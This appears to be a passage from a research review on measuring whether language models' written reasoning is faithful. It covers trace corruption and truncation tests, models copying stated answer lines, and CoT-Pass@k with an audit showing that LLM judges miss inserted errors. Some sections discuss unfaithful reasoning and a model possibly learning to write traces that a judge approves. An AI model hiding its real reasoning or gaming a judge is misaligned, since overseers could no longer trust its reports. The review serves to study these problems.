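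Wrong reference answers can mislead researchers even when they use only problems the model has already "solved". A problem with a wrong reference answer is selected only if the model gave the same wrong answer. If the alteration then leads the model to check its work and find the correct answer, the verifier counts the improvement as a failure. Such cases are probably rare, but they would be more common if the model had memorised the benchmark's published answers.

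### Mostly correct traces with one real error

A trace with one real error is different from these cases, even if the rest is right. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, the problem states that a body starts at height R, but step 2 of the solution says 2R. Suppose every later step follows correctly from 2R and the answer is wrong. An examiner might give most of the marks, because the method is right and the later steps are consistent. But the argument has a false premise, so the trace is flawed and the verifier correctly fails its answer.

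Partial credit can record valid steps that are lost when a trace is marked only as a failure. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on traces from a larger model that had ended in wrong answers. On MATH500, a 2-billion-parameter model scored higher after this training than after training on correct solutions written by people. They suggest that many of these traces were only partly flawed and contained valid steps that the small model could learn from.

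The researchers' other explanation is that the traces resembled text the small model would write itself. Rewording the human solutions with a language model also improved scores, which supports this explanation. Both explanations could be true, but the result does not show how much of the reasoning was sound. The researchers sorted the mathematics traces with Math-Verify, so some traces classed as wrong may have had right answers.

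Training on right-answer traces still helped more on Countdown, puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Three models that started near zero reached 16% to 21% after training on wrong-answer traces, and 34% to 38% after training on right-answer traces.

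## Whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning

To find out whether a model used the steps it wrote or already had its answer, experimenters change the reasoning trace and check whether the answer changes too. The results are easy to misread because a model can also work out the answer from the question or copy it from the end of the trace.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

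Many later studies use tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, a trace is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer, and post-hoc if the model writes it after the conclusion is settled. The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences each.

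In one test, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant wrote the rest of the trace from there before answering. Both tests measure how often the answer differs from the original one, not whether it is right. The table gives the results for five of the eight sets. The two middle columns show roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the cut or altered positions.

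| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without and with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88%, 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The assistant's final answers depended on its written reasoning far more in algebra than in school science. The degree of dependence was largely unrelated to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only 1 point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

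If an added mistake changes the answer, the model is probably not ignoring the trace. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without a trace, so it would probably have given the same answer whatever the trace contained. The model also wrote the steps after the added mistake, so it could have corrected the error, and the score doesn't distinguish a corrected mistake from an ignored one.

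Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with rows of dots, which gave no higher accuracy than answering without a trace. They reworded traces too, which made little difference. All four tests are still in use, for example in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026). Some researchers apply a stricter rule than the evidence supports. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version of the dots test that counts a trace as unfaithful whenever replacing it leaves the answer unchanged.

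### When models copy the answer line

Worked solutions in benchmarks often end with a line such as "The answer is 33". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that corrupting such solutions shows where the answer is written, not where the model does its computation. Garcia gave open models a GSM8K problem with a complete solution and asked for the answer. A program had corrupted the first, middle or last third of the solution, for example by adding 1 to the numbers or swapping plus and minus.

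Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, was right 97% of the time with intact solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third lowered it to 21%, a loss of 76 points. Garcia then replaced only the answer line with a filler sentence. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a loss of 4 points, and the largest loss, 6 points, came from corrupting the middle third. This suggests that most of the 76-point loss came from corrupting the answer line, not the last reasoning steps. The paper doesn't specify whether the 76-point loss was measured on 100 problems or 300, but a difference this large would be clear with either number.

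The filler sentence caused problems in other models. It mentioned verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. With a more neutral sentence, the model's accuracy on intact solutions was 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was present. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. Corrupting the last third of the solution made the model fail 74 of them when the answer line was present and 8 when it was absent. On competition problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces fell by 63 points with a stated answer and by 3 without one.

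In another experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately. The examples below are invented and use the shop that has 6 boxes of 8 pens, sells 15 pens and has 33 left. The percentages show how often each model answered GSM8K problems correctly in Garcia's tests.

| Steps | Answer line | Example | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33. The answer is 33. | 100% | 100% |
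| Wrong | Right | 6 × 8 = 46, 46 − 15 = 31. The answer is 33. | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33. The answer is 38. | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 × 8 = 46, 46 − 15 = 31. The answer is 38. | 2% | 5% |

An experimenter who corrupted the steps but left the answer line intact would record almost perfect recovery, even though the models had probably just copied that line. The steps had a much smaller effect than the answer line, though correct steps still raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40% when the answer line was wrong.

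Larger models copied wrong final answers less often. Each model was given the same 100 problems in the same format, with correct steps followed by a wrong answer line. Qwen 2.5-7B gave that wrong answer 59% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter version 6% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version once. The 32-billion-parameter model could answer 30 of the problems without being shown a solution, but it followed the wrong line on only 1 of the other 70.

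The rates depend heavily on the format and on how the researcher extracts the answers. When Garcia used a more forceful wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the right answer. It gave the exact wrong answer stated in the line 30% of the time, or 100% ignoring a stray minus sign. Mistral-7B followed the wrong line in 98% of cases and Qwen 2.5-3B in 63%. Phi-3-mini followed it in only 47%, but it was right only a third of the time even when the whole solution was correct.

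The position of the stated answer also matters. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time. The model therefore doesn't copy every number presented as the answer, and the end of the trace seems to have a particular influence on its answer.

### Reading a trace and writing one

In most of Garcia's experiments, the model reads a finished solution. To study what happens while the model writes one, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 200 problems and interrupted it after each step to ask for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% when it could finish. Its answers were therefore rarely settled at the start, and writing the steps seems to have helped. Even so, the model often ignored its own correct steps when it read a different answer after them. When Garcia added a wrong answer line to those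 steps, the model followed that line 69% of the time.

These results do not overturn those of Lanham and colleagues. Garcia describes one comparison as a replication of their method, but it used one small model, arithmetic instead of multiple-choice questions, and finished solutions instead of ones that the model continued after the mistake. Copying could still have affected the original tests. Lanham and colleagues' example trace ends by naming the correct option, so cutting its last sentence removes a stated answer along with any reasoning in that sentence.

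Garcia tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the effect almost disappeared in the largest, so current frontier models may not copy in the same way. The main results also apply only to traces that end with an explicit answer. Copying is less of a concern in corruption experiments that cut a trace early and let the model continue, unless the part they keep already contains the answer.

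### The question-only control

A model that can solve a problem without the trace will look robust to any corruption of it. Garcia therefore requires a comparison between accuracy with the intact trace and accuracy with only the question:

acc(question and trace) − acc(question only) > ε_min

Here ε_min is a minimum gap greater than zero, and a statistical test must also rule out equal accuracies. For Qwen 2.5-3B on GSM8K, the gap was 91 points (97% − 6%). On a set of 60 synthetic problems, it was 10 points (18% − 8%), which could easily have arisen by chance. The gap must be established before a fall in accuracy after corruption can show that a particular part of the trace mattered.

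Garcia's protocol for corruption experiments has three parts:

1. Measure accuracy with only the question, and check that the trace adds something.
2. Record where the traces state the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the answer always appears in the same place, Garcia recommends repeating the experiment with the answer removed. The synthetic problems illustrate why. Their last steps did not restate the answer, and their early steps defined the quantities that later steps used. Phi-3-mini, which passed the question-only check on this set, fell from 80% to 3% when Garcia corrupted the first third, but only to 70% when the last third was corrupted. On GSM8K, where the solutions end with the answer, corrupting the last third had the largest effect on the same model.

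The question-only run should also let the model write as much as the corrupted run does. A model that must answer immediately may fail a problem it could easily solve by writing its own steps. If only the corrupted run lets it write, the model can ignore the trace there and solve the problem afresh, and the question-only run will not show that it could do so. The models in the experiments of von Recum and colleagues had all solved every problem from the question by writing their own traces, so the gap for them is close to zero. Their results can show whether altering a trace causes a model to answer wrongly, but a right answer after the alteration does not show that the model used what remained of its trace.

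### Traces that a program can check

Judging prose involves disagreements about what counts as an error, but a program can check a trace that follows a formal procedure. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. The training traces were records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it could explore next and gives each cell *n* a score

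f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score off the list and adds that cell's neighbours, until it reaches the goal. The trace records every cell that A* adds or removes, with its costs.

The researchers' checker replays these operations in order. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a non-adjacent cell, removes a cell that isn't on the list, or never reaches the goal. It also checks whether the answer follows from the written steps, rejecting a trace if the model's final path differs from the path that the search implies.

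They then trained other models on swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. The table shows results on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind as the training mazes. The study does not include a no-trace result for mazes with loops.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10% | Not applicable |
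| Without loops | Matching | 80% | 98% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83% | 0% |
| Loops possible | Matching | 56% | 81% |
| Loops possible | Swapped | 89% | 0% |

Even models trained only on valid traces sometimes produced a correct path with an invalid trace, especially on hard problems. In a separate test with a smaller training set, only 52% of the correct paths for the hardest mazes came with valid traces. The checker rejects a whole trace for a single wrong operation in thousands of tokens.

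The swapped traces had nothing to do with the mazes, yet training on them produced equal or better accuracy. Writing a trace first helped, since the model trained without traces found only 10% of the paths, but it cannot have helped by performing a valid search of the maze. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers one way to think about this, arguing that the words in a trace carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that their ordinary English meaning may not reveal that state.

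The models with matching traces may still have used them, because the comparison is between differently trained models, and a model that never saw a useful trace may have learned another method. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots, but their assistant had not been trained to use them, whereas the maze models had learned to write irrelevant traces before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues report similar results after further training an 8-billion-parameter language model, but on mazes rather than ordinary mathematics.

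They also used reinforcement learning to improve the models that had learned from matching traces. In the model trained on mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. In the other model, accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and validity stayed at about 98%. Training that improves accuracy can therefore make traces less valid, though it doesn't always do so.

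### Arguments for a different answer

Most language-model traces are prose, which needs a different test. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of 12 open reasoning models' thinking. Their benchmark pairs 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law, with flawed arguments written by OpenAI's o3. The researchers counted only cases in which the argument opposed the model's original reasoning.

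For each output, o3 then identified which answer was supported by the reasoning, by any explanation and by the final answer. Han and colleagues call an output consistent if all the parts support the same answer, or if a later part openly explains why it departs from an earlier one. The inserted argument has causal influence if it changes either the answer the reasoning supports or the final answer. They count the reasoning as faithful only if the argument has causal influence and the outputs with and without it are both consistent.

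By this definition, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because their parts were inconsistent. Failures were most common in mathematics and code. After the researchers controlled for model and task, accuracy had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to faithfulness, so a high score from an answer check is weak evidence of this kind of consistency. When people checked 1,035 labels, o3 identified the supported answers much as they did (an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

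Under this definition of influence, reasoning that recovers from an inserted error can count as unfaithful, which is a problem for anyone studying recovery. Suppose someone inserts an argument that 28 pens are left, and the model explains why it is wrong, recalculates and answers 33, as it did originally. An experimenter interested in robustness would call this an ideal recovery, but because neither the model's conclusion nor its answer has changed, the reasoning has no causal influence under the formula and counts as unfaithful. Such cases probably don't account for most of the 49.7%, since most of the failures came from inconsistency, but the figure is still not the share of outputs in which a model ignored its reasoning.

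A consistency test can detect a mismatch between the thinking and the response that a final-answer check misses. In the late recoveries that Phan and colleagues found, the thinking ended on a wrong answer and the response gave the right one. A final-answer verifier passes that response, but Han and colleagues' test would fail it unless the response explained the change.

### When training rewards only the answer

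In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied how rewarding a model only for correct final answers affects the link between its reasoning traces and its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its traces.

Their measure of causal importance resembles the cutting test of Lanham and colleagues, but it uses probabilities. The researchers cut the trace after each token *k* and find the probability pₖ that the model would give its eventual answer at that point. They compare it with the probability p_T after the whole trace of *T* tokens:

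CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not. Every term is zero if the answer is as likely before the trace as after it, and the score is high if the answer becomes likely only near the end.

The other measure, sufficiency, is the share of traces for which GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer with or without the question. The researchers first delete the stated answer from the trace so that GPT-4o-mini cannot copy it. A trace can be sufficient even if some steps are missing or wrong, but a low score is a sign that the traces are too vague to determine an answer.

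Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 puzzles and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. In a puzzle about transforming a matrix, for example, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to general plans that didn't carry out the operations.

Yu and colleagues provide the most convincing evidence with a second set of models, which they trained to answer without writing any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models did about 5 points better on average than the models that wrote traces, but they did 18 points worse on puzzles where at least one measure was high. Like a question-only control, but applied to training, this comparison confirms that the traces contributed little to accuracy on the low-scoring puzzles, without relying on any judgement of what the traces contain.

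A high causal-importance score is harder to interpret than a low one. The researchers delete stated answers when they measure sufficiency, but their definition of causal importance doesn't include this step. A trace of irrelevant text that ends by stating the answer can therefore score high, because the answer may become likely only at the last line. Adding Garcia's answer-line test would be useful.

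Training can also make the final answer depend more on the written reasoning. On eight puzzles where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model on 64 worked traces from o3-mini before each reinforcement learning run. Causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the traces, and accuracy was also higher. Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency as well as correct answers raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. These results come from small models and mostly from puzzles, so the proportions may differ for larger models and ordinary mathematics.

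### What an unchanged answer supports

When a model still gives the right answer after researchers corrupt its written reasoning, it may have recovered from the error, answered without using the reasoning, or copied an answer that the corruption left intact. Controls can help distinguish these cases.

| What the controls find | What the unchanged answer supports |
|---|---|
| The model fails with only the question, the trace states no answer, and the continuation corrects the error | Recovery |
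| The model does equally well with only the question, and replacing the trace with an unrelated one makes no difference | Indifference to the trace |
| The trace states the answer, and changing only that statement changes the model's answer | Copying |
| The experimenter ran no controls | Any of the three |

Some results will be hard to interpret. If the model fails when given only the question and its continuation never mentions the error, the corrupted step may have been redundant because other steps contained the same information. A model can also do well when given only the question and still explicitly correct the error, in which case it may not have needed the rest of the trace to make the correction.

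The controls also average over many problems, while recovery, indifference and copying happen on individual ones. A model might need the trace for 60 problems out of 100 and solve the other 40 without it. Its average gap would be large, yet most of the answers that stay the same after corruption could come from those 40. To reduce this ambiguity, experimenters can run the question-only control several times on each problem and report recovery separately for the problems the model cannot solve without the trace.

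## CoT-Pass@k: requiring a judge to approve the reasoning

An answer check accepts flawed reasoning whenever the final answer is correct. One remedy is to have a judge read the traces that reach correct answers and count only those whose reasoning it approves. The best-known score of this kind is CoT-Pass@k, which researchers use when a model attempts each problem many times. It measures whether the written steps are sound, not whether the model used them to reach its answer.

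### From Pass@k to CoT-Pass@k

Pass@k, called pass@N in the sampling study described earlier, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem ends with the right answer. Researchers usually draw a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the *c* that are right. They then calculate how often a random choice of *k* attempts from the *n* would include a right one:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

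Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no right answer. CoT-Pass@k uses the same formula, but *c* counts only attempts with both a right answer and reasoning the judge approves. Both scores are averages over all problems in a benchmark.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 10 times and is right 4 times. There are 45 ways to choose 2 of the 10 attempts, and 15 of them contain no right answer, so Pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or about 67%. If the judge approves only 2 of the 4 right attempts, 28 of the 45 pairs contain no approved attempt, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 28/45, or about 38%.

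The 29-point gap disappears at *k* = 10, because the sample then includes every attempt. Both scores are 100%, although the judge still rejected half of the right answers. When *k* equals *n*, a problem contributes to the gap only if the judge rejects every attempt with a right answer.

### A dispute about reinforcement learning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@k in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* to settle a dispute about training that rewards right final answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had compared models trained this way with their base models. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues suggested that the base model could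 already produce all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training only made it find them sooner.

Wen and colleagues objected that a base model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and drew up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up in Pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead in CoT-Pass@k at every value of *k*. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on one with many physics questions. It was also absent in mathematics when training started from a model that had already learned from a stronger model's traces.

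They concluded that rewarding only right answers also makes correct reasoning more common, and they gave a mathematical argument for why it should. The training method compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Let *p* be the share of sound traces, α the chance that a sound trace ends with the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed trace, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group, the average advantage (the amount by which an attempt beats the group, in units of σ) is

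(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound traces

−p(α − β)/σ for flawed traces

If α is greater than β, training makes sound traces more likely on average. The size of the increase depends on how often flawed traces reach the correct answer, which happened about three times as often in the olympiad data as in the physics data.

The argument applies to averages, and an individual flawed trace that reaches the right answer still earns the same reward as a sound one, so training reinforces it too. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model soon answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, though, the judge approved only about 70% of the traces that reached the right answer on the median question. Training could not correct the rest, because when every attempt at a question is right, the rewards are all equal and provide no training signal.

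Some of their evidence for better reasoning is independent of the judge. They trained fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of reinforcement learning, and copies trained on later traces answered more new problems correctly. This held even for later traces in which the judge had found errors. The result suggests that the traces became better training data, though the test measured only final answers.

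### How the judge earned its place

The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. It received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer. It was prompted to look for calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts and missing steps, even when the final answer was correct, and then to decide whether the reasoning was free of errors.

Wen and colleagues ran the judge three times on each trace and reported three versions of the score. A trace passed under the "any" rule if at least one verdict was favourable, under "majority" if at least two were, and under "all" if all three were. They argued that repetition reduces mistakes. If each run had an independent 30% chance of approving a flawed trace, all three would approve it only 2.7% of the time. But the runs use the same model on the same text, so if the judge misses an error once, it is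 likely to miss it again.

The researchers also checked difficult cases by hand and printed ten. In one problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The base model counted 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the model reached the right probability, 115/256. The judge rejected the solution because the model had wrongly excluded colourings with adjacent blue corners.

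In all ten printed cases, as in this one, the base model reached a right answer and the judge found an error. These cases are good evidence that the judge's rejections can be justified, but they do not show how often it approves a flawed trace. Wen and colleagues add that, for every difficult case, at least one of the three rules gave the correct classification. That is a weak test, because whenever the three verdicts are split, the "any" rule accepts the trace and the "all" rule rejects it, so one of them has to be right.

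For the version published in 2026, Wen and colleagues repeated the AIME comparison with two larger judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. These judges approved slightly fewer traces but mostly agreed with the original judge, and the trained model kept its lead. Taşaltı and colleagues reply that judges would also agree with each other if they all based their verdicts on the final answer.

The judges agreed less on the trained model's traces than on the base model's. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the base model's errors being more obvious. The same explanation could weaken their main result. If judges catch obvious errors but miss subtle ones, a model with subtler errors will score higher even if just as many of its traces are flawed. Wen and colleagues also mention that their training results could mean the model learned to write traces in which this judge finds no error.

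### Five versions of 720 solutions

Taşaltı and colleagues tested the judging step directly by inserting errors into traces and giving them to judges. They used the original prompt, with small additions for problems in other languages, and took the majority of three verdicts. The 720 original solutions all had right answers. They came from Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the models in the token-limit tests described earlier, working on five sets of mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese.

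A program made four altered copies of each solution:

1. In one copy, it changed a single number between 40% and 70% of the way through the trace. It never chose a number that appeared in the question or the answer.
2. In another, it deleted the last quarter of the trace and put the right answer back at the end.
3. In another, it changed only the final answer.
4. In the last, it replaced the right answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared in the trace.

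Wrong numbers were close to the originals, for example one or two higher, or with two digits swapped. The judges were DeepSeek's large V4-Flash, the mid-sized Qwen3.6-35B, and R1-distill, the audit's name for the 8-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues had used. The examples below are invented and use the shop with 33 pens left. The percentages are the shares of solutions each judge approved.

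| Version | Example | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33. The answer is 33. | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed | 6 × 8 = 46, 48 − 15 = 33. The answer is 33. | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| End removed | 6 × 8 = 48. The answer is 33. | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33. The answer is 34. | 18% | 34% | 71% |
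| Same wrong answer throughout | 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 15 = 34. The answer is 34. | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing one number in the trace leaves the final answer correct, so any extra rejections must come from reading the steps, but there was no measurable increase. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the data rule out a change in the approval rate of more than 1.5 points in either direction, and for R1-distill a change of more than 5. Removing the last quarter of the trace lowered approval by 3 to 8 points. This drop may overstate how well the judges notice missing reasoning, because the deletion left a visible break in the text.

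Changing only the final answer, and none of the steps, lowered V4-Flash's approval rate by 75 points and Qwen3.6's by 64. R1-distill, the judge CoT-Pass@k uses, dropped by only 20 points and still approved 71% of these solutions. These approvals don't directly affect CoT-Pass@k, because its answer check already removes wrong answers, but they suggest that R1-distill often misses contradictions between the last step and the stated answer.

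The last two versions give the same wrong answer, but only one has a trace that agrees with that answer. This consistent version contains more false statements, so a judge that checked the mathematics should not approve it more often than the other. V4-Flash approved it 7 points more often, and Qwen3.6 approved it 20 points more often. The audit concludes that agreement between the trace and the answer dominates these two judges' verdicts.

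This conclusion is stronger for Qwen3.6 than for V4-Flash, which still rejected three quarters of the solutions in which the trace and the answer agreed. V4-Flash may have solved the problems itself and found the answer wrong, or detected false equations near the end. R1-distill does not fit the pattern, because it approved the consistent version 9 points less often.

The judges also seem more likely to approve a wrong answer when it looks plausible. When the wrong number appeared throughout the trace, Qwen3.6 approved 71% of solutions if the number was within 1% of the right one, but 26% if it was more than double. The size of the change made little difference when only the final answer was altered.

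Stricter voting did not help. Under the "all" rule, V4-Flash approved 90% of the solutions with one changed number and Qwen3.6 approved 81%, both about the same as their rates for unaltered solutions. R1-distill approved 42% of the altered solutions but only 36% of the unaltered ones. It often ended without a proper verdict, which this rule counts as a rejection. When it did return all three verdicts on an unaltered solution, they disagreed 22% of the time.

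### A gap that shrank from 20 points to 4

Taşaltı and colleagues then measured how much the judge changes the score. They compared four older solvers from the Qwen2.5 family with six newer ones from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Each solver attempted every problem in four competition sets 64 times, and Qwen3.6 judged the solutions with right answers. The gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points for the older solvers and 4.1 points for the newer ones. One of the newer solvers had no gap on any of the four sets. With a Gemma 4 model as the judge, the averages were almost the same, at 19.9 and 4.4 points.

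The audit treats the small gap as a failure of the metric. On this reading, judges approve nearly any trace that agrees with its answer, so the metric adds little once a solver's correct answers come with such traces. But the gap would also shrink if the newer models reasoned better, leaving the judge less to reject.

The judge's individual verdicts lend some support to the second reading. Among solutions with right answers, it approved 61.6% of those from the older solvers and 94.8% of those from the newer ones. The judge must therefore have been reacting to something in the text besides whether the answer was right, even though it missed the inserted errors. Many of the older solvers' mistakes may have been as blatant as those that Wen and colleagues printed.

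Nobody graded these traces by hand, so we don't know how many of the approved ones were sound. In the study of miracle steps described earlier, people judged 38% of Qwen3-4B's right-answer solutions flawed, while the judge in the audit rejected only about 5% of the newer solvers' right-answer solutions. The models, problems and grading rules differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to suspect that the judge missed many flaws. Newer models could well reason better and also make mistakes that are harder to catch.

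The choice of *k* also contributes to the difference. At *k* = 64, one approved solution is enough to credit a problem, and the newer solvers often had dozens of solutions with correct final answers to the same problem, while the older solvers usually had at most eight. The judge rejected all of these solutions in only 1 of the 287 cases where a newer solver was right more than 32 times out of 64, but in 80 of the 116 cases where an older solver was right eight times or fewer.

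Comparing problems with the same number of correct answers removes this effect, and a clear difference remains. When a solver was correct only once or twice, the judge approved the reasoning behind 23% of the older models' correct answers and 66% of the newer models'.

At *k* = 1, by contrast, the gaps were nearly equal, at 2.7 points for the older solvers and 2.0 for the newer ones. The judge rejected more than a third of the older solvers' correct attempts, but the gap was small because only about 7% of their attempts were correct. The newer solvers were correct in about 38% of attempts, and the judge rejected about one in twenty of those. Similar gaps can therefore result from very different rejection rates, which a paper omits if it reports only the gap.

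Taşaltı and colleagues considered three other explanations for why newer solvers lost fewer points when a judge also had to approve their reasoning. Higher accuracy alone does not explain it. On the Turkish olympiad, two older solvers and one newer one had the same Pass@64, 59.4%, but requiring the judge's approval lowered the older solvers' scores by 44 and 47 points and the newer one's by 19. Model size does not explain it either, since the drop was no smaller for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than for the 7-billion-parameter version. The difference between older and newer solvers also remained when the researchers compared only Qwen models with thinking mode switched off. They acknowledge that comparisons between model families cannot show what caused the change.

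The result bears only indirectly on the dispute about reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues used an older solver, Qwen2.5-32B, and the audit confirms that CoT-Pass@k scores differ from Pass@k scores for models of that generation. But the audit undermines the assumption that an approved trace is sound, and the claim about the trained model depends on that assumption.

### Judgments that ran out of tokens

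Judges, like solvers, have an output limit, and a judge that reaches it while still reasoning gives no verdict. The audit's majority rule compares approvals with rejections and ignores missing verdicts. A solution with one approval, one rejection and one missing verdict fails because it has no majority. A solution with three missing verdicts also fails, although no judge has found anything wrong with it. If each judge had an independent 50% chance of reaching the limit before giving a verdict, one solution in eight would receive no verdicts.

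The limit was 16,384 tokens in the main tests of thinking-mode solvers. When judging Qwen3.5's solutions to the competition problems, Gemma 4 reached the limit in 33% to 54% of its judgments, and Qwen3.6 in at most 18%. Across the newer solvers in thinking mode, the average gap on the same solutions was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6.

Taşaltı and colleagues recalculated the scores, counting every judgment that reached the token limit as an approval, to see how much of the gap came from missing verdicts. Gemma 4's gap shrank by 93%, to about 0.4 points. The true share due to missing verdicts is probably smaller, because some of those judgments would have ended in rejection. Even so, the token limit could have caused most of the gap measured with this judge.

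By contrast, the judges' actual verdicts account for most of the older solvers' large gap. After the same recalculation, at least 15.2 of the 19.7 points remained with Qwen3.6 and at least 12.5 of the 19.9 with Gemma 4. Raising the solvers' own limit did not change the gap in the cases tested. On English AIME problems, it raised Pass@64 from 40% to 97%, and CoT-Pass@64 rose by the same amount.

### How far the audit reaches

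The judges' prompt listed calculation errors as faults even when the answer is right, so it did not allow judges to overlook the inserted errors. Those errors may still have been too small to count as flawed reasoning. In the invented example, the trace says that 6 × 8 = 46 but then subtracts 15 from 48, so the argument works if the reader treats 46 as a typo. The real traces each had one wrong number and were far longer, with medians between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens on the competition problems. Without the prompt's rule, a grader who disregards minor slips could reasonably approve most of them.

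Taşaltı and colleagues also did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, and some of the edits probably fell in side calculations that the solution never used. The text after each edit stayed as the solver had written it, whereas a model usually carries a real mistake into its next steps. The experiment therefore shows that these judges miss isolated wrong numbers, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would miss an invalid argument.

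The researchers reply that harmless slips cannot explain why V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 approved wrong answers more often when the whole trace agreed with those answers. That is a good reply for those two judges, but it does not apply to R1-distill. The researchers also argue that if the edits were too mild, the judges check even less than the audit suggests. It seems more likely that mild edits make the judges look worse than they are, because the audit counts approving a trace with a harmless slip as a miss, even though approval may be the right decision.

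The researchers selected the unaltered solutions for their correct answers, and nobody confirmed that the reasoning was sound. Some of the 7% that V4-Flash rejected may contain flawed reasoning, as may some of the 93% it approved. The approval rate for unaltered solutions therefore does not measure the judge's accuracy on sound reasoning, though comparisons between versions of the same solution are unaffected.

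The newer solvers had at most 9 billion parameters, so the gap might not shrink for larger ones. The researchers respond that size made no difference among the older solvers, which is relevant but covers only one model family. None of the judges was a leading company's strongest model, either. The researchers point out that V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 are both larger than the judge the metric specifies but missed the changed numbers just as often.

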